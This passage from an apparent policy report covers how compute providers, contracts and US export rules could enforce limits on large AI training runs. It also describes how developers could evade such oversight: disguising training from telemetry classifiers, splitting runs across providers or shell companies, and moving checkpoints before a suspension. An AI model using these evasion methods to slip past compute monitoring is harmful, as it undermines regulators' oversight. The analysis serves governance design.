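Musk's wording would be hard to enforce even if the agreements contain it. American courts generally enforce a term only if it is definite enough for them to recognise a breach and choose a remedy. "Harm humanity" could cover a single fraud committed with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, or it could cover only a catastrophe. NDTV speculated that Musk might even apply it to political bias. It is also unclear whether the wording covers harm done by Claude while it runs on Amazon's or Google's chips. Because the wording concerns what an AI does, training a model without a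 permit wouldn't trigger it, however large the run, unless the model later caused harm.

The post doesn't name anyone to decide whether harm has occurred. Willison presumes that Musk, whose company trains a rival model, would decide. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years and worried less about the provision than about Musk changing his mind.

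There is no standard of proof either. If Anthropic sued, SpaceX would probably have to show that harm was more likely than not, which could take months of evidence about what the model did. Contracts can avoid this delay by letting a party act on a reasonable belief, leaving a court to decide later only whether the belief was reasonable. A reasonable belief might justify switching off some chips for two days, but it is a weak basis for permanently taking away a data centre that a developer relies on.

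The remedy, to "reclaim the compute", is just as vague. It could mean switching off every chip at once or giving 90 days' notice. The post doesn't specify whether Anthropic could first copy its models off the machines, whether it would keep paying, or how it could get the chips back. Shutting down Colossus 1 might not stop a training run, because Anthropic said it would mainly use the site to serve Claude's users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Its customers would lose service while any training continued elsewhere.

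### More precise conditions in other contracts

SpaceX's contract with Google has a much clearer condition. SpaceX had to deliver an agreed number of GPUs by 30 September 2026. If it missed the deadline and a one-month grace period, Google could end the contract or take fewer chips at a proportionally lower fee, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The companies could check delivery records to see whether SpaceX had met the condition. The term was meant to protect Google against late delivery, but a rule on training could use the same structure.

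Under some of Anthropic's other agreements, capacity depends on events outside the developer's control. Its amended prospectus of 2 November listed total commitments of about $895.4 billion. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), about $213.8 billion of that was in agreements that a party could terminate, or that depended on conditions such as the supplier obtaining finance, facilities or regulatory approvals. For example, $34.9 billion of the commitment to Lambda, a neocloud, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. The chip designer AMD's commitment depends partly on agreed pricing and financing terms.

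Another such condition could be a training permit, which the developer would have to show before it got access to a large cluster. Governments have some time to require this, since Anthropic expected to pay only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by the end of September 2027. But a condition that applies only before delivery would not cover a second run on the same chips, so the contract would have to require a permit for each large run.

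The passages that Cape Fear Advisors and Willison quote do not mention limits on how Anthropic may use SpaceX's chips, or a right for SpaceX to suspend or audit Anthropic. The agreements may well include such terms, since ordinary cloud contracts usually have an acceptable use policy and some right to suspend a customer.

A usage policy may achieve little unless the seller checks for violations, as Anthropic's experience with its own customers shows. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its policy provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. A data-centre company should find it easier to monitor one very large tenant than Anthropic does to monitor all its customers, but it would still need the right to inspect what the tenant is running.

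Nvidia has reportedly limited the share of its chips that foreign cloud providers may rent to Chinese AI developers. Such a limit suits export control because it depends on who the customer is, and a provider can check its compliance using its own rental records. It does much less to limit the size of a training run. If the limit were 10%, for example, a provider with 220,000 H100s could still rent 22,000 of them to one Chinese developer, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 130 days. The developer could also rent from several providers that each stayed within the limit.

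### A notice period compared with a training run

With 220,000 H100-class chips running at 40% utilisation, a developer could do a great deal of training during a 90-day notice period:

**220,000 × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 7 × 10^26 FLOP**

That is almost seven times the threshold in California and New York, which such a cluster would reach in about 13 days. Suppose SpaceX discovered on day 5 that a customer was training without a permit. If it could suspend the customer that day, the run would stop at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than 40% of the threshold. If it could only give notice, the customer would pass the threshold about eight days later and keep the chips for another 82 days after that. Notice would interrupt a run on this cluster only if the run still needed more than about 7 × 10^26 FLOP when SpaceX gave notice.

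The initial non-cancellable period lengthens the delay. If a customer on the October terms began a run on 1 December 2026, SpaceX couldn't end even the first agreement by notice until about April. By the start of April, 220,000 H100s could have done about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. SpaceX could act sooner only if the agreements let it suspend or terminate for a breach.

The real Colossus 1 contains H200 and GB200 chips as well as H100s, according to Thubron (2026), in *SpaceX will help power Claude with 220,000 Nvidia GPUs*. GB200s are considerably faster than H100s, which raises the cluster's peak speed, but mixing chips makes high utilisation harder to reach in a single run. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Even half of it would be more than three times the legal threshold, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact mix.

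Notice can still deter a developer that needs the same chips to train its next model or serve its current one. It would deter the developer less if other chips were already on order, or if the model it was about to finish was worth more to it than the contract.

### What an enforceable clause would need

Drafters could fill most of the gaps in these contracts with ordinary commercial terms:

- The trigger should be something the provider can measure. Musk's phrase is not, but a provider can count chips and hours, much as Google could count the GPUs that SpaceX delivered. On a cluster the size of Colossus 1, the developer should have to show a permit before a large run starts.
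- The provider needs a right to inspect records, which the published descriptions don't mention. Because Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it would have to declare what it uses elsewhere and let an auditor check the figures.
- Someone other than the provider and the developer should decide whether a breach has occurred, within days. Musk's post appears to leave that decision to Musk.
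- The clause should set two standards of proof, where the post sets none. Reasonable grounds could justify a short suspension, but ending the contract should require proof that a breach was more likely than not.
- The provider must be able to suspend a run immediately, even during a non-cancellable period. SpaceX's right to give 90 days' notice is far too slow.
- The remedy should be limited to what the breach requires. Where Musk's wording would reclaim "the compute" as a whole, a provider could stop the training job, hold the partly trained model in storage and leave the chips that serve users running. Google's option to take fewer chips is a commercial version of the same idea.
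- The provider should have a duty to suspend when the appointed decision-maker tells it to. SpaceX may choose whether to use its 90-day exit, and it could use the threat to demand a higher price. The clause should therefore also bar the provider from renegotiating during a suspension.
- The regulator should receive a copy of the clause. SpaceX's agreements are not public, so a regulator that relied on press reports wouldn't know whether SpaceX had any right to act.

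The parties would also have to agree who pays for a mistaken suspension. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic's rent to SpaceX will be about $100 million a day, so a two-day suspension of all the chips would waste about $200 million of compute. A provider that had to refund that money would hesitate to act on incomplete evidence, but one that was paid regardless would have little reason to be careful, especially if it competed with the developer. It might be better for the developer to keep paying rent during the suspension and for the regulator to compensate it if the suspension proved to be a mistake, but that would need legislation and a large enough public budget.

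## Customer checks, metering and suspension by cloud and data-centre operators

To make good use of a right to suspend, a provider needs to know who its customer is and roughly how much computing power that customer has used. Governments dealt with a similar problem in banking by making banks identify their customers, keep records, question suspicious transactions and refuse some of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes much the same role for companies that supply computing power, which it calls "regulatory intermediaries" because they stand between the regulator and the developer.

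Heim and colleagues describe four roles for a provider. As a securer, it would protect models and data from theft. As a record keeper, it would store who used which chips and for how long. As a verifier, it would check that customers are who they claim to be and that their use matches what they declared. As an enforcer, it would restrict or cut off access. Heim and colleagues keep verification separate from enforcement. A provider might cut off a customer because of police intelligence that its own checks could not have produced, or it might discover a breach and leave the response to the regulator.

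The provider identifies the customer, decides whether to give it access to the chips, meters its use, notices when a run may be near the threshold, asks for the permit, and suspends the run if there isn't one.

### Identifying the customer and its owners

Providers already collect customers' names, payment details, tax numbers and IP addresses, mostly for billing and fraud prevention. A determined customer can fake much of this. But few customers ask for enough chips to train a frontier model, so a provider could investigate each one closely, as banks do with high-risk clients. That may include commissioning an intelligence report on the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer.

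The US Department of Commerce proposed a much broader check on 29 January 2024. US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners (Miller & Chevalier, *Trade Compliance Flash*, 2024). They would also have had to report large AI training runs by those customers. The Secretary of Commerce could have prohibited or set conditions on customers from certain countries (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). Providers would have had a year to set up their checks once the rule was final (Mondaq, 2024).

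The identity check applied to every foreign customer, however small. Heim and colleagues note criticism that this would do little to stop hackers, would intrude on privacy and would make US providers less competitive. They limit their own scheme to customers large enough to train frontier models.

The proposal has stalled. The AGORA database of AI laws and policies lists it as not yet enacted in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025, and Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a final rule since. According to the Federal Register text reproduced by Justia (2024), the identity check is based on Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021 and left in place when he returned to office. The AI reporting duty came from Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. Commerce could therefore probably still finish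 the identity check, but it would need a new legal basis for the reporting duty.

Even if fully implemented, the rule would have done little to enforce a training threshold. It covered only foreign customers, because the emergency economic powers behind it don't extend to purely domestic dealings, so an American developer renting from an American provider would have gone unchecked. Commerce could have made a provider cut off a foreign customer with a record of malicious hacking, but Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later.

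A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives data centres 90 days to obtain a licence if they provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb* (2026). To comply, they need to know where a customer has its headquarters, but not whether it has a permit to train AI models.

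### Allocating chips and metering their use

The best time for a provider to question a customer is before giving it access to the chips. A customer that orders tens of thousands of AI chips with fast links between them probably plans to train a large model, and the provider can ask it to declare its purpose and show a permit. Heim and colleagues suggest that each provider list the configurations it sells that could train a frontier model efficiently, and question only the customers who order one of them. They estimate that 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. With a peak of 10^15 operations per second per chip and the same utilisation, it would take about 38,000, so a provider that screened only for orders of 60,000 would miss some customers it should question.

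Once a customer has the chips, the provider can estimate the customer's computing from the number of chips and the rental time on the invoice. The table shows how many H100-hours it takes to reach 10^26 operations at different levels of chip utilization.

| Assumption | H100-hours needed | Time on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers at full speed | 14 million | 29 days |
| 16-bit numbers at full speed | 28 million | 58 days |
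| 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation | 69 million | 145 days |

A customer that has used fewer than 14 million H100-hours can't have passed the threshold on that provider's chips, so the provider doesn't need to investigate further. Above 14 million, the provider needs better evidence of how much computation the customer has done. Chips have built-in counters of the instructions they execute, and the provider may also be able to measure how fast data moves in and out of their memory. A customer using a cluster of 220,000 H100s would reach 14 million H100-hours in less than three days, so the provider would have to add up usage every day rather than wait for the monthly invoice.

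Chip-hours measure a customer's total use, not the compute used to train any one model. A developer that trained five models with 2 × 10^25 operations each would use the same number of chip-hours as one that trained a single model with 10^26. The provider can ask the customer which jobs ran when and compare the answer with its network records, since chips that exchange no data with each other are probably not working on the same model.

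### Telling training from other work

A customer could also claim that it is only doing inference, which means running finished models for its users. In most circumstances, the provider's own terms of service forbid it from reading the customer's code and data to check, but it can look for physical traces of training. During training, a chip runs data forward through the model, works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. Inference uses only the forward pass, which takes about half as many operations as the backward pass.

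By 2024, software trained on readings from AI chips could sort AI workloads by type with about 95% accuracy in tests where customers weren't trying to hide anything. Heim and colleagues doubted it would be as accurate in a commercial data centre, where software and hardware vary more, and thought even a 5% error rate might be too high.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether AI training can be detected even when it is disguised. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power draw, temperature and memory use. Their classifier, trained on 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to detect them. The classifier averaged about 92%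 accuracy on disguises it had not been trained on, but its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases. The largest machines tested had eight GPUs, so nobody yet knows how well the method works on a cluster of 20,000.

A customer or operator with full control of the machine could falsify these readings, because they pass through software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five seconds of data. They also tested four ways of disguising training, all of which slowed it, by between 28% and 69%. One was particularly hard to detect because it hid small updates to a few added parameters among long stretches of inference. A classifier not trained on this disguise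 caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%.

Rahman and Tajdari report a false-alarm rate of 3%. At that rate, a provider that checked 200 inference clusters once a week during a long training run of about 20 weeks would wrongly flag about six customers a week, or 120 in all. It could ask six customers a week to explain themselves but couldn't suspend them all, so classification is accurate enough to start an inquiry but not to justify ending a run.

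Reinforcement learning may be harder to classify, even when a developer isn't hiding anything. The model generates many answers, which looks like inference, and then updates its parameters using scores for those answers. That resembles the disguise that gave Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble. California counts reinforcement learning towards its threshold, but neither study lists it among the kinds of training it covers. Until someone tests whether reinforcement learning can be classified reliably, a provider would do better to count all of a customer's chip-hours and let the customer prove that some were inference.

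### What a colocation landlord can see and stop

The table compares what a cloud provider and a colocation landlord can each see and do.

| | Cloud provider | Colocation landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Each account holder | The tenant, often not the tenant's customers |
| Number and type of chips | Exact | What the tenant declares or staff can count |
| Hours of use | On the invoice | A guess from power use |
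| Readings from the chips | Usually available | None |
| Traffic between servers | Visible | Usually not visible |
| Power | For each server | For a rack, a tenant's area or the whole site |
| Ways to stop a run | Revoke the login, cancel the job, disconnect servers | Lock the doors, cut the power or the outside connection |

Some cloud customers rent "bare metal", meaning they control all the software on the machine. The provider then loses most of the readings from the chips but still controls the network, so this arrangement falls between the two columns.

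Cutting a tenant's outside connection may not stop a training run, because the training data is usually on site. Cutting the power will stop it, but also shuts down everything else on the same supply.

Power use can still reveal AI training. Training keeps thousands of chips near their rated power for days or months, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), while demand for inference varies with users' requests. The chips in a training run also compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to find this rhythm with a single meter on a building's supply, even when its pace drifts. The meter must take at least two readings a second. With five minutes of data, the method detected at least 96% of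 undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

An operator could hide the rhythm by widely varying the amount of work in each step. The strongest form of this concealed up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of the runs over a full day. In small training experiments, this variation also made a model need between 93% and 267% more compute to learn as much.

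These results are promising, but the power data came from a simulation. Kimpson and colleagues also assumed that one job used nine-tenths of the site's computing power, so a landlord with 20 tenants would probably need a separate meter for each. Other machinery that runs in a regular cycle could also trigger a false alarm.

A landlord also can't work out the number of chips from power alone. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* lists the H100 at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000. Neither chip necessarily draws its full rating. At full power, chips drawing 14 megawatts could be 20,000 H100s or 14,000 B200s, and the B200s would do more than 1.5 times as much computing. The landlord's meter also measures the power used by other processors, storage and perhaps cooling.

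Malaysia plans to collect data on both chip numbers and power use from data centres. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November 2026 that companies planning data centres would have to disclose the operator, the location and how many GPUs they are bringing in (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Operators would also have to report their electricity use and, according to Tom's Hardware, identify their hyperscale customers, the largest users of computing. The government expects to put a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the duty to declare GPUs will cover only those under US export controls.

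Malaysia wants to stop companies from importing restricted chips and quietly re-exporting them, which Johari acknowledged had happened. A site that imports 10,000 GPUs but uses hardly any electricity would stand out. The disclosures would do less to enforce a training threshold, because a cluster of unrestricted chips could go unreported however large it is, and the announced duties don't cover what the chips compute. Johari has not said whether officials will inspect sites or record serial numbers.

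A dispute over a data centre in Johor shows how little a landlord may know about who uses the chips on its site. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips there on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. YTL Power, which owns the site, called reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and said that it supplied space, power, cooling and connectivity. It also said that the new US rule on remote access did not affect its colocation services. After the United States blacklisted Speedmatrix, Malaysia's investment agency prepared to issue non-binding advice that operators should not host the company or lease space to it.

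### Suspensions so far

When a run nears the threshold, the provider should ask for the permit and check it with the regulator. If there is no permit, the provider can stop the job or, as Heim and colleagues also suggest, reduce the number of chips it uses. Cloud providers have cut off customers many times, though the best-known cases were unrelated to the size of a training run.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) suspended Parler, a social network popular with the American right, in January 2021. On 9 January, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would lose its hosting late the next day. AWS said Parler had breached its usage policy, citing 98 posts that it said encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service, since the contract also let AWS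 suspend a customer in breach immediately. A provider with such a clause can evidently act in little more than a day. But AWS wrote the policy, judged the evidence and decided when to act. Parler was back online with another host about five weeks later.

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services because of its ownership. Nayara sued in Delhi, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension, and Microsoft restored the services by 30 July. Providers can act very quickly on an ownership check, but one worried about its own legal risk may cut off a customer before establishing that the rule applies.

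Microsoft took much longer to act against an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale. Microsoft forbids the use of its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, seven weeks after the report, it said it had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It had relied on its own business records and hadn't read the customer's data, which supports the view that a provider can learn a lot from such records. However, Microsoft needed journalists to show it where to look, and an earlier review, published in May, had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The Guardian also reported that the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's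 data centre within days of the first article, before Microsoft acted.

A developer could move an unfinished model even faster. Training software regularly saves the model as a checkpoint so that a run can resume after a fault. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters may take up about 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 20 minutes. If a provider warns a developer a day before suspending its account, as AWS did with Parler, the developer can copy the checkpoint and resume training elsewhere. The provider should therefore lock the storage at the same time as it stops the job.

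A provider that suspends a developer should not delete anything. In May 2024 Google Cloud accidentally erased the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, because someone had left a setting blank when creating it. Members couldn't use their accounts for about a week, and UniSuper recovered partly because it had backups with another company. A developer suspended by mistake loses some time, but it might never recover a deleted model.

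### Ways round the provider

The simplest way to avoid notice is to use several providers. A developer could rent 220,000 H100s for six days from each of three companies in turn and carry the checkpoint along. Each company would see about 4.6 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold, but the finished model would have taken almost 1.4 × 10^26. (Training on several sites at once is also possible, but that depends on the links between them.)

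Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a training run among providers to stay under the threshold is harder than it sounds. Each new generation of models usually takes about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to divide the next run among more than ten providers. Few companies have clusters that large. Their argument works for a run of 10^27 operations, but a developer that wants to go only slightly over the threshold needs just two providers. Heim and colleagues also want providers to record the rate of computing, not only the total, which would help here because using 220,000 chips is suspicious even for six days.

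A shared register of large runs would deal with the problem more directly. Before allocating a large cluster, a provider would enter the customer, its owners, the number of chips and the permit, and the register would add up what the customer had used with other providers. If the regulator kept the register, providers would only need to learn whether they could go ahead, and they wouldn't see each other's customers. That should reduce the competition-law objections that Heim and colleagues expect if providers exchange such data themselves.

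A developer could evade the register by renting through shell companies that appear unrelated, and checking their beneficial owners may not reveal the connection. According to The Business Times, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore financed Megaspeed through Speedmatrix, which pledged its equipment as security. Such a lender may have influence over a company without owning any of it, so the provider should also ask who pays, who lends and whose staff will use the chips. Unlike a colocation landlord, a cloud provider can compare the answers with its login records.

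Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to developers that own their data centres, but they recognise that these developers would have a strong motive to report falsely. They suggest whistleblower protection, direct inspections and revocable operating licences. Physical measurements are more useful here than elsewhere because a regulator could meter the building's power supply without trusting any of the company's software. Gargiulo and Kulp's more precise probe, however, would need access to individual machines and probably inspectors on site.

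Confidentiality weakens customer checks even when everyone is honest. Malaysia's trade ministry has no details of data centres' customers in China, which an analyst quoted by The Jakarta Post finds understandable because most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. A statute can override those agreements, but customers may still fear that a provider will use what it learns. Anthropic, for example, rents from Google, which trains competing models. Heim and colleagues propose that providers pass on details only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. They also hope that secure areas inside chips will let a customer prove a fact about its run, such as the compute used, without revealing anything else, but nobody had fully validated this in commercial use when they wrote.

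These checks apply only within the country that imposes them, so a customer turned away in one country can rent in another that doesn't require them. Strict rules may also push customers and providers abroad. Heim and colleagues suggest selling advanced chips only to countries that supervise their own providers, much as access to the American banking system depends on a country's controls on money laundering. They admit that this could hurt the US chip industry, and it would work only while the United States and its allies make the best chips.

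## Export licences that continue to bind after delivery

The United States already regulates some chips in other countries through its Export Administration Regulations. These bind later owners as well as the first buyer, which a sales contract usually can't do. A company that buys Nvidia servers second-hand in Malaysia still needs an American licence to send them on to China.

The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and any "transfer (in-country)" (a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country). They apply to an H100, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule extends them to chips made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, issues the licences and can attach conditions to them.

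A developer in Beijing can also use a chip remotely while it stays in a Malaysian data centre. Until an interim US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, it was unclear whether this required a licence.

### From shipping chips to renting them out

BIS first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The rules did not expressly cover renting, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), so Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips still appeared free to rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced chips. Some of those chips served Chinese customers remotely, and others probably ended up in China.

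The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Some countries would have had an allocation of total processing performance (TPP), and the Bureau of Industry and Security planned to count each licensed shipment against that allocation unless the buyer had its own authorisation. A customer could also have imported up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence.

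The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. It covered the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. This is the closest US export control has come to a limit on training compute, but it restricted sending a finished model abroad, not training it.

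Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), by then under President Trump, announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed the policy on direct sales to China, replacing a presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, in the same document that introduced the rule on remote access.

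### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The new rule adds section 744.24 to the regulations. It requires a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" (the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned). These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group consists of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

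An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out as follows:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s**

A data centre exceeds the limit if it rents 758 or more H100s to Chinese companies. The National Law Review puts that at 95 servers of eight chips each, and gives the equivalent as 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 223 B300s. At 700 watts each, 758 H100s draw only about half a megawatt.

At 40% utilisation, a year's work on those chips comes to:

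**758 × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 10^25 FLOP**

The customer would need about a year to reach the European threshold and more than ten years to reach the American states' threshold of 10^26. The limit is therefore far below what a frontier training run needs, but 758 chips are enough to fine-tune models or serve a fair number of users. That fits the purpose given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), to keep foreign adversaries from running advanced models as well as training them.

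Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast a customer can compute, while the thresholds in AI safety laws are based on the total number of operations used to train a model. A Chinese company could use 757 H100s for five years without triggering the new rule, but a data centre that gave it access to 20,000 for one day would need a licence.

### Linked data centres and indirect customers

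Operators can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's chips between buildings, because the rule adds up access across "linked data centers". These need only a digital link, and they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A developer could instead rent 757 H100s from each of 27 unrelated companies, for a total of more than 20,000. To train one model on all of them, it would have to connect the sites itself. That might turn them into linked data centres, but the operators might not know about the connection. Training across so many sites would also be slow, so this approach seems more useful for serving users than for a frontier training run.

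Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule is unclear on whether an operator must count different Chinese customers together. Two unrelated companies with 400 H100s each would be under the limit separately, but together they would have 12.7 million TPP. A cautious operator will count them together, since the text refers to access for "companies" in the plural.

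The rule also covers some work for a customer's own customers. If a Singaporean start-up rents 1,000 H100s and trains a model for a Chinese company, the data centre needs a licence once it knows about the arrangement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that the rule also applies if the customer merely provides models to such a company. Operators may therefore have to add contract terms, much like the flow-down clauses in chip leases, that require customers to disclose whom they serve.

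BIS made one exception for work it considers harmless. An operator doesn't need a licence if the customer uses the chips only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that ranks videos or suggests products in an online shop. The exception requires the arrangement to be reported to BIS and doesn't cover generative models. This is the only part of the data-centre control that depends on what the chips are computing, and it will be hard to check. Recommender systems also need training, so an operator can't use signs of training to detect a customer that is secretly building a language model. Unless the operator can inspect the software, it will probably have to rely on the customer's word.

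### When installed chips need a new licence

BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, even if the chips stay in the same racks under the same operator. Suppose a Malaysian operator legally imports 20,000 H100s and rents 600 of them, totalling 9.5 million TPP, to a Chinese company. If the company asks a year later for another 200, the total would be 12.7 million TPP, and the operator would need a licence before agreeing. It would need one even if it had bought the servers second-hand and never dealt with an American exporter. US companies that run data centres abroad are not exempt either, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

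The operator should at least know about the duty, because an exporter that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to restricted use requires one (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). BIS can also write to a company and require a licence for particular items or recipients, which should let it act on a specific suspicion without first amending the regulations.

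Before shipping to a data centre, suppliers must check how it screens its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls those customers. BIS wanted to stop companies from using restructurings and spin-offs to escape the rule. If the operator can't or won't answer, that raises a "red flag", and BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. The regulations already counted awareness of a high probability of such use as knowledge.

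This presumption addresses a weakness in many customer checks, which let a supplier protect itself by not asking questions. A data centre bound by confidentiality agreements with its clients now has to choose between keeping those agreements and receiving its next shipment of chips. But an operator that has all the chips it wants can ignore its supplier's questions, and BIS would then have to find its own evidence.

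Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, they must have the licence by then, and applying for it isn't enough. The provision refers to a "significant volume of compute power" without defining it, although BIS probably means the limit of 12 million TPP.

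### Licence conditions in Southeast Asia, Brazil and the Gulf

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them there, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion to China too high in these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add others. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), officials will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS.

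Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need this licence, but their suppliers must report every month. The reports list the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its total processing performance, the number sold and the date. These records would be very useful to a regulator enforcing a training threshold, because they would show where someone was assembling a large cluster months before it was ready. But the reports currently cover only five countries and go to officials looking for smuggling.

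A licence for a particular buyer can contain much more detailed conditions. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a form of advance approval for foreign data centres. Operators might have to give BIS details of their customers and security measures, and the host government had to promise that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The Diffusion Rule kept this idea and required operators to have no ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies. They also needed a credible plan for physical security, cybersecurity and human rights, according to BIS. BIS abolished the data-centre approval in November 2026 but kept the general programme it came from.

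The best-known conditions of this kind involve G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that used to rely partly on Chinese suppliers. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding assurance agreement that they had worked out with the American and Emirati governments. G42 had also agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its assurances. Enforcement is therefore largely up to Microsoft, which would have to bring a claim against a company it partly owns.

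A licence gives the US government a more direct remedy. Later in 2024 BIS allowed chip exports to a data centre that Microsoft runs in the United Arab Emirates. Axios reported that Microsoft had to keep out people from countries under US arms embargoes and anyone on the Entity List, the export blacklist. If Microsoft breached that condition, BIS could penalise it or refuse the next licence without going to arbitration.

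The quantities have since grown a great deal. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. At 40% utilisation, 35,000 chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 37 days, even at the 16-bit speed of the older B200, about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second. The published conditions concern security and the identity of users. They do not limit the size of a training run or require tests of the resulting model, but the licences are confidential and may contain other terms.

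The November 2026 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to the Emirates unless only certain preapproved entities are involved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS will therefore still be able to set conditions there, mostly when a buyer wants more chips.

### Whether BIS may regulate computing services

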